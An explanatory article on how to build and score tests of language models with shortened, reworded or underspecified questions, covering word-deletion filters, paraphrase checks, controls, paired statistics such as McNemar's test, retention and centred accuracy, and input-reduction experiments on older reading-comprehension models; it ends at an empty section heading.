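# Testing language models on shortened and reworded questions

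## What can be lost when a question is shortened?

People who ask language models questions in chatbots, assistants and search engines word the same question in different ways. One person types "Which mountain is the tallest in Scotland?", another types "tallest mountain Scotland", and both want the answer "Ben Nevis". Researchers therefore test whether a model's answers stay correct when they shorten or reword a question. The results are easy to interpret only if the altered question still has its original answer, and often it does not. Some words can be removed without changing the answer, but the answer depends on others, including some very short ones.

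### Questions with and without a passage

In reading-comprehension question answering, a model must answer a question from a passage it is given. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collects 16,000 yes/no questions, most of them from Google searches, and pairs each with a Wikipedia paragraph. One question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" Its paragraph mentions only one appearance by the team in the finals of that ice-hockey championship, a loss in 2016, so the answer is no.

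In closed-book question answering, the model gets only the question and must answer from what it retained in training. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, named this setting after the closed-book exam, for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand. Their example is "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?", which the model must answer with "1882".

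A passage can supply what a shortened question leaves out. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of question-answering datasets, point out that "Where did Einstein die?" may become "Where did he die?" in the middle of a conversation. The shortened question can't be answered on its own, but it can be if it comes with a paragraph about Einstein's last years. *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about models, which are likely to give the right answer even to an ambiguous or incorrect question when they also have a passage.

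*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) requires a closed-book question to have self-contained and precise wording, a clear type of answer and level of detail, and exactly one correct answer, which must not change over time. A single detail can determine whether a question meets these requirements. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, gives "Who was the US president in 1995?" as an example of a question with a stable answer. Without the year, the question would be about the current president, and its answer would change whenever the president did.

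Many real questions fail these requirements even before they are shortened. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions, a widely used collection of Google searches, are ambiguous. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers to questions from that collection that their model had supposedly got wrong, and judged 17 of the questions unanswerable without more context. One was about the latest version of Microsoft Office 2010, which depends on when the question is asked. So a model may get a shortened question wrong because of a problem that was already in the original.

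### Function words, and why people leave them out

Function words are the grammatical words of a language, such as articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. Content words are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives, numbers and names. A language gains new content words all the time, but its set of function words hardly changes. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) examined 186 languages and found that all of them have few function words, which speakers use very often.

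The border between the two groups is blurry. For their English experiments, Yang and colleagues used a list of 116 function words that left out pronouns, because deleting a pronoun often removes a participant in the event. In one of their examples, "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" becomes "dog happily chasing dog garden". Most readers can rebuild the scene, but they have to infer that it happens in the garden.

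Many people learned to write like this by using search engines. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* calls this "keyword-ese", strings of words that people expect a search engine to understand but would not use to ask a person. Huston and Croft (2010) report in *Evaluating Verbose Query Processing Techniques* that the queries in one log of about 15 million from the MSN search engine averaged 2.4 words.

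Shortening a question helped with older search engines, which mainly matched the words of a query against the words of documents. Huston and Croft sent long questions from the Yahoo! Answers site to Yahoo and Bing and found that nothing they tried improved the results as much as making the question shorter, for instance by cutting "if i am having a" from the front of "if i am having a lipid test can i drink black coffee". But when "tightening from within my chest" was shortened to "tightening chest", both engines returned advertisements for exercise regimes. The benefit also does not extend to search tools that use language models. Rogue Scholar's *Why entering your query in natural question leads to better result* (2024) describes a comparison in which dropping common words from sentence-length queries helped an older word-matching method but hurt a ranking method built on BERT, a language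 model that Google released in 2018.

People also shorten their questions because they are in a hurry or type the way they talk. A newer reason is to save money, since the companies that run language models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) quote "Talk short. Drop grammar. Save token." as the advice that goes with the so-called caveman style.

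Standard test sets contain little of this shorthand. Rogers and colleagues note that the makers of datasets of "natural" questions filter out queries that are not well-formed questions. A high score on such a dataset is therefore evidence of how well a model answers questions written as full sentences, and shortened versions need to be tested separately.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

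A tester can do three quite different things to the Roosevelt question while seeming only to reword it.

| Change | New wording | What a competent reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words that grammar makes redundant | when Franklin D. Roosevelt born | Gives the same answer |
| Rephrasing with the meaning kept | What is Franklin D. Roosevelt's date of birth? | Gives the same answer |
| Deleting information the answer depends on | when was Roosevelt born | Asks which Roosevelt, or states an assumption |

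Both shortened wordings in the table are reduced questions, meaning that words were removed and none were added. Only "when was Roosevelt born" is underspecified, meaning that it lacks the information needed to fix a single answer, because it could also refer to Theodore Roosevelt, who was born in 1858. Yet it is the more grammatical of the two, so a question's grammar is a poor guide to how much information it has lost.

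Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, count a grammatical cue as redundant when readers can recover the meaning without it. They took the subject, verb and object from real sentences, removed the grammatical endings, put the two nouns in random order and asked people which noun did the action. English speakers chose correctly in about 89% of cases and Russian speakers in about 87%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Readers can easily tell what did the chewing from "dog", "bone" and "chewed", but they can't tell who helped whom from "Ray", "Lu" and "helped".

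That experiment removed word order and endings rather than function words, and it covered only three-word clauses without pronouns, so the 89% does not apply to shortened questions. But shortened questions probably show the same pattern, in which most sentences keep their meaning and a minority lose it completely. An average over ordinary sentences can therefore be high even if every sentence that depends on grammar fails. English often uses function words to mark who did what. Removing "was" and "by" from "Who was Lu helped by?" leaves "Who Lu helped", which reverses the roles.

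A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep a question's meaning and correct answer, but it can change either, so someone has to check that the new question still has the same answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided paraphrases in their tests of reading-comprehension models because they judged that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

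Function words can carry information that an answer needs, and prepositions of direction are the clearest example. "Flights from Paris to London" and "flights to Paris from London" both shrink to "flights Paris London". Whichever direction a reader picks, the answer will be wrong for some of the people who typed those three words. If nine in ten of them want to leave from Paris, a reader who always assumes so will be right nine times in ten, and no skill in reading English can raise that figure, because the shortened question no longer specifies the direction. Deleting a word does little damage when one reading is far more likely than the rest, but a lot when two readings are about equally common.

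Search engines ran into this problem years ago. Early engines discarded very common words, called stop words, often with little harm. But Stanford NLP's *Dropping common terms*, a page from a 2008 textbook, warns that "flights to London" is likely to lose its meaning without the "to". To illustrate a later update, Google gave the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", which had returned results for Americans going to Brazil because the engine did not account for "to". Engadget's *Google now understands more conversational search queries* (2019) gives another example from that update, "Can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Without "for someone", it becomes a question about filling a prescription in general.

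Removing a time word such as "before" or "after" can also change a question's meaning. The answer to "Who was US president before Lincoln?" is James Buchanan, but with "after" it is Andrew Johnson. Removing "was" and the preposition from either question leaves "who US president Lincoln", which looks most like a question about Lincoln.

Deleting "not" is worse, because the shortened question can still look complete. "Which planets do not have moons?" has the answer Mercury and Venus. Without "do not", it becomes "Which planets have moons?", whose answer is the other six. A reader who sees "flights Paris London" can notice that the direction is missing and ask about it, but nothing in the planets question shows that words were removed. The competent response is to list the six planets, and a tester who marks that list against the original answer will record an error that no reader could have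 avoided. Good behaviour therefore depends on what is visible in the shortened question, and the original answer is sometimes the wrong standard for judging it.

When a reader can tell that a question is missing something, asking a question such as "From Paris or to Paris?" is safest if the possible meanings are about equally likely or a mistake would be serious. Otherwise it is quicker to answer and state the assumption, as in "Assuming you mean Franklin D. Roosevelt, 1882", so the other person can correct it.

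### Two opposite failures

Oversensitivity means changing the answer when the wording has changed but the meaning has not. A model that gives 1882 for the full Roosevelt question and 1884 for "when Franklin D. Roosevelt born" is oversensitive. Undersensitivity means keeping the same answer and confidence after needed information has been removed or changed. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as complementary problems. In one example, a BERT model read a passage about Fort Caroline, which the Spanish captured and renamed San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, the model gave "San Mateo" a probability of 98%. When the researchers replaced Fort Caroline in the question with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the model still answered "San Mateo", with a probability of 99%.

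Jia and Liang had drawn much the same contrast three years earlier, under the name overstability. In their example, one sentence has Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and another has Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words but report different events, and an overstable model treats them as equivalent. Jia and Liang edited the passage, whereas Welbl and colleagues altered the question.

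An unchanged answer is therefore a good sign after a harmless deletion or a true paraphrase, but a warning sign after a loss of information. A test that covers only one of these cases is easy to pass for the wrong reason. For example, a program that ignores the question and always returns the first name in the passage would look perfectly stable on a test of paraphrases alone. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, addresses this with separate test subsets for over-sensitivity and over-stability.

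An unchanged answer to an underspecified question is only a warning sign, because it doesn't show how the model reached the answer. A model that replies "1882" to "when was Roosevelt born" may have sensibly guessed that the question meant Franklin, the Roosevelt most people mean, without stating that assumption. Or it may have responded to the surname and the word "born" without recognizing that the question was ambiguous. Supplying a passage makes the answer even harder to interpret, since a model has little else to choose if the passage contains only one date. For this kind of reason, *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* judged the reading-comprehension setting inadequate for measuring how well a system interprets the question itself.

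### Hallucination, overconfidence and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. It differs from undersensitivity, although one reply can show both. "Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in 1882" is true, so it is not a hallucination even if the person asking meant Theodore. If a model is asked a complete and unambiguous question about when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born and invents a date, it is hallucinating, but not because the question was shortened.

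A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence each and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The confidence can be a percentage written in the model's answer or a probability that researchers compute from its output. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence is little evidence of overconfidence, since a model with accurate confidence would get about one in ten such answers wrong.

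Abstention means declining to answer, or asking for clarification instead. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 closed-book questions, allows for this by grading each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a reply counts as an attempt. One question asks for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. The expected answer was Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo. A model replied that it could find no such player, suggested that the name might be slightly different, and asked for further details, such as the teams he had played for. Replies like this were among those whose grades varied most when the automatic grader was run ten times on the same text.

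## How is a test of shortened questions built and scored?

A test of shortened questions compares how one model does on original questions and on altered versions of them. The tester picks questions with known answers, shortens or rewords each one, and checks that the answer is still the same. The tester then asks the model every version under the same conditions and compares the results question by question. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a weakness of the model.

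### Choosing the questions

Every question needs a single answer that a program or a person can check. The easiest answers to check are numbers, "yes" or "no", and the letters of multiple-choice options. Adeyemi and colleagues used 11,465 questions with such answers, including school maths problems, yes/no questions with a passage, and science questions with four options. But guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right and about a quarter of the four-option ones. Guessing rarely works when the model has to write its own answer, but then somebody has to decide whether "Ben Nevis, near Fort William" counts as "Ben Nevis".

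The model should also be able to answer a good share of the questions in their original wording, because rewording can only lower its score on questions it would otherwise get right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on rephrased questions. One of them, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, got only 0.9% of 1,129 difficult factual questions right in the original wording. That is about ten questions, too few to show whether rewording does any harm.

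### Three ways of deleting words

The simplest rule is to delete every word on a fixed stop-word list. Anyone can reproduce the result exactly, but the rule deletes a listed word no matter how the question uses it. For example, a list that contains "did" and "will" turns "Who did Will Smith marry?" into "Who Smith marry?"

A part-of-speech filter avoids some of these errors. A program called a tagger first labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, according to its place in the sentence. The filter then deletes the words in certain classes. Different taggers make different mistakes, so a tester should record which tagger and version they used.

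Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used two kinds of filter. One deletes a single word class, such as all nouns or all determiners (words like "the" and "this"), to show how much that class matters. The other keeps only a few classes, such as nouns and verbs. This is closer to how people type keywords, but when accuracy falls, the tester can't tell which of the missing classes caused the drop.

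Learned compressors use another model to choose which words to keep. Some use a small language model to estimate how predictable each token is from the words before it, and drop the most predictable ones. A token with a predicted probability of one half carries one bit of information, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand carries about ten. Predictable words are often function words, but they can also be names, such as "Roosevelt" after "Franklin D." A newer compressor, LLMLingua-2, uses a classifier trained to choose which tokens to keep.

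Adeyemi and colleagues used LLMLingua-2 at a setting that keeps about half of the tokens. On science questions with four options, it deleted the letters that marked the options, and accuracy fell to 6–7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In one maths problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which makes $18. The compressed version left out the four eggs for baking, so a model that answered $26 would have done the sum correctly. Adeyemi and colleagues point out that LLMLingua-2 was meant for long prompts. It is a poor tool for studying grammar because it also deletes content.

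### The five-level filter

Adeyemi and colleagues' main method was a part-of-speech filter with five levels, L0 to L4. It uses the Penn Treebank tags, a standard set of labels for English words. The table gives each level's rule and its result on a question about the inventor Nikola Tesla and one of his investors, John Jacob Astor.

| Level | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0, unconstrained baseline | Change nothing | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? |
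| L1, telegraphic | Delete determiners (DT), prepositions and subordinating conjunctions (IN), coordinating conjunctions (CC), particles (RP), "to" (TO) and modal verbs (MD) | What did Tesla spend Astor 's money ? |
| L2, keyword only | Keep only nouns (NN, NNS, NNP, NNPS), verbs (VB, VBZ, VBD, VBN, VBG) and cardinal numbers (CD) | did Tesla spend Astor money |
| L3, noun-phrase skeleton | Keep only nouns and cardinal numbers | Tesla Astor money |
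| L4, 15-token budget | Apply L3, then keep the first 15 tokens | Tesla Astor money |

L1 removes only the word "on". The auxiliary "did" stays because the Penn Treebank gives it the same tag as any other past-tense verb. At L2, "did" remains but "What" is gone, so the result looks like a yes/no question, and "yes" is a sensible answer to the words the model received.

L2 also deletes adjectives and "not". "Which mountain is the tallest in Scotland?" becomes "mountain is Scotland", and "What did Tesla not spend Astor's money on?" becomes the same five words with or without "not". Adeyemi and colleagues designed the levels so that a change in accuracy from one level to the next comes from the words deleted at that step. But the step from L1 to L2 deletes pronouns, question words, adjectives, adverbs and negations together, so a fall in accuracy there is weak evidence that the model needed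 grammar.

Even L1 deletes words that affect a question's meaning. The Penn Treebank tags "no" as a determiner and "before" as a preposition, so L1 removes both. "Which planets have no moons?" becomes "Which planets have moons ?", and "Who was US president before Lincoln?" loses "before", which it needs to identify the right president.

The paper's formula for L2 keeps every verb tag, but its list of rules leaves out VBP, the tag for present-tense forms such as "are" and "have", so "Which planets have moons?" could shrink to either "planets have moons" or "planets moons". The filter also removes words from the whole message, including passages and answer options, and the 15-token limit at L4 can cut off the last options. If the filter deletes every word, the program sends the original text instead. A tester should count these cases separately, because the model answers the full question but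 the result is recorded as if the question had been shortened.

### Protecting words that an answer depends on

Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, removed negations such as "not", "no" and "never" and question words such as "who" and "why" from the English stop-word list in NLTK, a language-processing toolkit, so that the filter would not delete them. Another program looks for the names of people, places and organisations and protects every word in them, which keeps the article in "The Hague" and the "of the" in "University of the Pacific". With these protections, the Tesla question becomes "What Tesla spend Astor's money?"

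Chokshi also built a part-of-speech filter that removes less than L2. It keeps adjectives, question words and negations as well as nouns, verbs and numbers. Finally, the program checks that every original question still has its question word and question mark.

Neither filter protects words of direction and time. NLTK's list includes "from", "to", "before" and "after", so "flights from Paris to London" still loses its direction. If the test is meant to show whether a model needs grammar, the tester should protect these words too, even though the questions will change less. On 1,242 prompts, Chokshi found that deleting only articles and auxiliary verbs removed 12% of the tokens, compared with 30% for the protected stop-word list and 35% for the part-of-speech filter. If the test is meant to imitate real searches, it is better to delete the direction and time words, because people leave them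 out, and then mark the questions that no longer have a single answer.

### Checking the new versions

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases in several stages. GPT-4.1 mini wrote rewordings of each question, and a program removed those too close to the original. For each rewording, the program divided the number of words the two versions shared by the number of words in the shorter one, and it rejected scores of 0.8 or higher. "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" and "What is Franklin D. Roosevelt's date of birth?" share three words, if "Roosevelt's" counts as "Roosevelt", and the shorter question has six, so the score is 0.5. A rewording that only added "please" to the original would score 1 and be rejected.

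GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information. A separate model checked for entailment in both directions, because a check in one direction would miss either added or lost details. People also reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and agreement that the two questions asked the same thing was 92–98%, depending on the dataset. That agreement is high, but if up to 8% of the pairs differ in meaning, those differences could explain a drop in accuracy of a few points.

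These automatic checks are unsuitable for reduced questions. Every word of a reduced question comes from the original, so the overlap is always 1. Entailment models are also unreliable on text without grammar. Adeyemi and colleagues tested their entailment model on 70 pairs per level that were supposed to have the same meaning. It wrongly classified 2.9% of the pairs as different in meaning at L1, 28.6% at L2 and half at L3.

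People therefore have to judge whether a reduced question is still answerable. They should not see the original first, because anyone who has read it will fill in the missing words from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis similarly had 14 volunteers label newly written test items without knowing the intended answers. The volunteers could flag any item that was ambiguous, ungrammatical or dependent on outside knowledge, and the researchers kept an item only if nobody had flagged it and every label matched the intended one. Most items were labelled by only one volunteer, though, and one person can easily miss an ambiguity.

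For reduced questions, it makes sense to ask each judge to write out the full question rather than answer it, because a judge may not know the answer. If most judges turn "did Tesla spend Astor money" into "Did Tesla spend Astor's money?", the model's failure to name what he bought is not evidence of a weakness. The tester can then report accuracy separately for questions that people could restore and those they could not.

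### Asking every version under the same settings

Each version of a question should go into a new conversation so that the model can't use the full question to answer a shortened one. The model version, instructions, reasoning setting and maximum answer length should stay the same, and a closed-book test also needs web search switched off. Most testers set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random.

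Adeyemi and colleagues used the same instruction at all five levels but lowered the maximum answer length from 400 tokens at L0 to 300, 200, 150 and 20 at L1 through L4. A model that reasons before it answers can reach the 20-token limit before giving its answer, so a drop in accuracy at L4 may come from the answer limit as well as the shorter question.

Every version also has to be marked the same way, and the marking should use the known answer. Chokshi instead measured how closely the reply to a shortened prompt resembled the reply to the full one. That shows whether the reply changed, but a model that makes the same mistake both times gets a high score.

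Requests for clarification need a separate grade, such as the "not attempted" grade that Faghih and colleagues used for factual questions. Otherwise "Which Roosevelt?" would count the same as an invented date. Some of the scores below require every reply to be marked right or wrong, so the tester should decide in advance how to count requests for clarification and also report how many there were.

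### Controls

When accuracy falls after a deletion, the cause may be the kind of words deleted or their number. To tell which, a tester can delete the same number of words at random. If the filter removes three words from a question, the control removes three random ones. The tester repeats this with several random choices because losing "Tesla" does more harm than losing "on". If deleting function words lowers accuracy by 6 points and random deletion lowers it by 20, function words matter less than the average word. If both lower it by 6, there is no evidence that function words matter more or less than other words.

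Adeyemi and colleagues did not test random deletion, but they ran the compressor LLMLingua-2, set to keep about as many words as L1. On the maths problems, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 77% with full questions, 66% with LLMLingua-2 and 47% at L1. They conclude that the losses come from the amount deleted, but the 19-point gap between two methods that kept about the same number of words suggests that it also matters which words are deleted.

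A no-question baseline measures how much of the score a model can get without the question. The model answers from only the answer options or only the passage. If it gets 45% of four-option questions right from the options alone, when random guessing would get 25%, the options contain clues to the answer. Shortening a question can then seem harmless because the model hardly needed the full version. In closed-book tests with free answers, this baseline is close to zero.

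The control testers most easily forget is asking the unchanged question again. Even at temperature 0, the same question can get a different answer, because rounding in the computer's calculations depends on details such as which other requests the machine is handling, and a tiny difference can change which token the model chooses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same command twice on a benchmark suite of 25,282 questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points, but 1.31% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Other changes that should have made no difference, such as using different hardware, altered 2.4–2.8% of answers. The paper also cites work on reasoning models in which accuracy moved by as much as 9%.

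In a small test, the total can stay nearly the same while many individual verdicts change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) counted how often models rejected flawed items. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 on one set and 8 of 18 when asked again, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of them. Without a repeat run, a tester could have attributed the seven changed verdicts to a new wording.

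### Scoring the answers in pairs

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions, each in full and in reduced wording, with these results.

| | Right when reduced | Wrong when reduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in full | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Wrong in full | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The accuracy change is the reduced score minus the full score. Here accuracy falls from 80% (160 of 200) to 74% (148 of 200), a change of −6 percentage points. This is the net result of 20 losses and 8 gains.

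The flip rate counts only the losses, as a share of the questions the model got right when they were shown in full. Here it is 20 out of 160, or 12.5%. This makes the damage look worse than it is, because it leaves out the gains. Some of the gains are luck, though, since a model that guessed afresh on the 40 questions it first got wrong would get about ten right.

Published papers often define the flip rate differently. Kübler and colleagues count changes in both directions as a share of all questions, which would give 28 out of 200, or 14%. Faghih and colleagues compare the original answer with the majority result across the paraphrases, so one bad answer among five good ones does not count as a flip.

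McNemar's test, published in 1947, is used to judge whether the gap between losses and gains could be due to chance. If shortening made no overall difference, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. For b losses and c gains, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which here is (20 − 8)² / 28 = 5.14. The p-value is about 0.02, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely.

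The statistic leaves out the 172 questions on which both versions had the same result, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If a tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 200 questions, the same fall from 80% to 74% would have a p-value of about 0.15 and would not be statistically significant.

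The value of 5.14 is uncorrected. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it, which here gives 4.32 and a p-value of about 0.04. Kübler and colleagues prefer to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which is also safer when few answers change. For 20 losses and 8 gains, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.036. With fewer than six changed answers, the exact p-value can't fall below 0.05, even if every change is a loss.

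Tests with many models, datasets and levels need a further adjustment, because 40 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold produce about two false positives on average even if nothing has changed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* used Holm's method, which starts by requiring the smallest of 40 p-values to be below 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125. The result from the 200 questions would not meet that threshold. Several reduced versions of one question also don't count as separate questions, since a model that doesn't know the answer will probably miss them all.

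A test with many questions can give a small p-value even when the effect is small. With more than 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a fall of just 0.3 points. A report should therefore give the size of the change, with a margin of error, next to the p-value. For the 200 questions, the 95% interval for the fall in accuracy is about 1 to 11 points.

### Retention

A fall of 6 points means more on a yes/no test, where guessing already gives 50%, than on a test with free answers. Retention allows for this by measuring how much of the model's above-chance performance survives:

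R = 100 × (reduced score − chance) / (full score − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%, so R = 100 × (74 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 89%. The same two scores would give 80% on a yes/no test and 92.5% with free answers, where chance is about zero. An R of 100 means the score didn't fall, 0 means it fell to the level of guessing, and a negative value means it fell below that level.

Retention becomes unstable when the full score is close to chance. If a model falls from 30% to 28% on four-option questions, R is only 60%, although it lost just 2 points. The formula comes from work on sentence pairs by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who show the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test items, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this up to 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the 200 questions here, it would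 run from roughly 80% to 98%.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of words to delete. If the model scores 45% from the options alone, 45% can reasonably replace 25% in the formula, which lowers R from 89% to 83%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made a similar comparison with medical yes/no questions, after cutting the accompanying passages down to nouns and verbs. Four models kept 83–96% of their gain over the baseline when the baseline was chance, but only 51–73% when it was their score without any passage.

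### Answer bias and centred accuracy

Damaged input can also push a model towards one answer. A model given shortened questions may answer "yes" to nearly every one that it can't interpret, even if it still assigns "yes" a slightly lower probability when the right answer is "no". Plain accuracy then drops sharply, which makes it look as if the model had lost all the information.

Centred accuracy corrects for this. For each answer, the tester takes the model's score, usually the logarithm of the answer's probability, and subtracts that answer's average score across all the questions in the same condition. The answer with the highest remaining score counts as the model's choice. For example, "yes" might average −0.2 and "no" −1.8. If "yes" scores −0.4 and "no" scores −1.2 on one question, the model's choice before centring is "yes". After centring, "yes" has −0.2 and "no" has +0.6, so the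 choice becomes "no". The model gave "no" a much higher score than usual on this question, but not high enough to outweigh its general bias towards "yes".

Centring can change the retention score substantially. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without the nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% with them. Its retention was 22% on raw accuracy and 49% after centring.

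Centring does not require the correct answers, but it treats any overall preference for one answer as a bias. If 80% of the correct answers are "yes", a preference for "yes" is partly justified, and removing it can lower the score. Raw accuracy is also what matters to the person asking the question, because they receive the model's actual reply. Centred accuracy is better for estimating how much useful information the model still extracts from the damaged text. Centring works only with a fixed set of answers and a model whose answer scores are available, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had to use raw accuracy for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7.

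## What did earlier reading-comprehension models do with incomplete questions?

Reading-comprehension models from 2017 to 2020 usually learned from one dataset at a time. Many trained on SQuAD, a set of about 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and answered new questions from the same dataset by marking a stretch of words in the paragraph. Researchers found that such models could often give the right answer after a question had lost nearly all of its words. Yet another model of the same period could fail after a deletion that a person would hardly notice, such as an "at".

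### The words that people need

Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2017), in *Learning What is Essential in Questions*, asked crowd workers to mark the essential terms in 2,223 elementary-school science exam questions. A term was essential if changing it would change the question's meaning. It was not essential if the correct answer stayed the same without it, even if the question became ungrammatical. On average, the workers judged fewer than a third of the terms essential.

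One question was "One way animals usually respond to a sudden drop in temperature is by", with the options sweating, shivering, blinking and salivating. Without "drop" and "temperature", a reader cannot tell whether the answer is sweating or shivering. A question-answering program called TableILP received both words, but it matched only "animals" with its stored knowledge and chose a wrong option.

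The researchers then hid some of the terms behind asterisks and let people answer that there was not enough information. Hiding the 12% of terms rated most essential made 51% of the questions unanswerable. When 80% of the terms rated non-essential were hidden, people could still answer 65% of the questions. A question counted as answerable if people felt able to attempt it, even if they chose the wrong option.

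Word class was a poor guide to which terms mattered. Workers marked 77% of scientific terms as essential, but only 47% of proper nouns and 32% of verbs, so a filter that keeps every noun and verb would keep many words that the workers considered inessential. The experiment provides no evidence about function words because the researchers excluded stop words from the start, including words like "after" that an answer can depend on.

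### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method called input reduction to find which words a model's answer depends on. The method deletes the words that matter least to the model for as long as its answer stays the same, and it often left only one or two words.

A word's importance is the fall in the model's confidence when that word is missing. If x is the question, y is the model's original answer and x₋ᵢ is the question without its i-th word, the importance of that word is

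g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where f is the probability that the model gives to y. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, the word's importance is 0.30. If the probability rises, the importance is negative. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Calculate the importance of every word still in the question.
2. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
3. If the model still gives exactly the same answer, go back to step 1. Otherwise, undo the last deletion and stop.

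An exact calculation requires running the model once for each word. Feng and colleagues used a faster estimate based on the gradient, which measures how much the probability changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Both methods selected the same words for deletion.

Step 1 has to be repeated because a word's importance depends on which other words are left. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word in one round and the least important in the next, after only one other word had been removed.

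Always deleting the least important word can also leave the question longer than necessary, when a different early deletion would have allowed more deletions later. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several partly shortened questions at once. Their program considered up to five of the least important words at each step and looked for the shortest question that still produced the same answer.

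DrQA, a model trained on SQuAD, was tested with input reduction, which shortened the question but always left the passage whole. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in 1899 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", DrQA answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", DrQA gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

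Another case shows where a question stops making sense. In the passage, two American football teams prepare for the Super Bowl, the Panthers at San Jose State's practice facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. DrQA, which gives separate probabilities for the first and last words of its answer, answered "Stanford University" at every step.

| Question | Confidence in first and last word | Word deleted next |
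|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

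After the first deletion, a person can't answer the question because it could refer to either team. But "Broncos" was the least important word for DrQA. Its confidence dropped sharply only when "Where" was removed, which suggests that it used "Where" to select a place and that its choice of Stanford depended little on the team's name.

To check that the reduced questions were nonsense, Feng and colleagues took 200 SQuAD questions that DrQA had answered correctly and gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. They scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the expected one, so "Charles III" scores 80 out of 100 if the expected answer is "King Charles III". The workers averaged 80.58 on the full questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones, whereas DrQA had answered both versions of all 200 correctly.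 They also showed people each reduced question next to one of the same length made by random deletion. People preferred the reduced question only 54% of the time, so the words that DrQA supposedly needed most looked almost random to them.

These results don't show that DrQA could answer most shortened questions. Input reduction keeps only deletions that leave the answer unchanged, so accuracy is the same on the reduced questions as on the full ones by design. A ten-word question has 1,022 shorter versions, and the method needs to find only one very short version that works. Somebody in a hurry would type "Tesla Astor money" rather than "did", and the result for "did" doesn't show how often DrQA would correctly answer questions like "Tesla Astor money". To estimate accuracy under ordinary shortening, a tester has to choose the deletion rule before seeing the model's answers.

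### Overconfidence, and training against it

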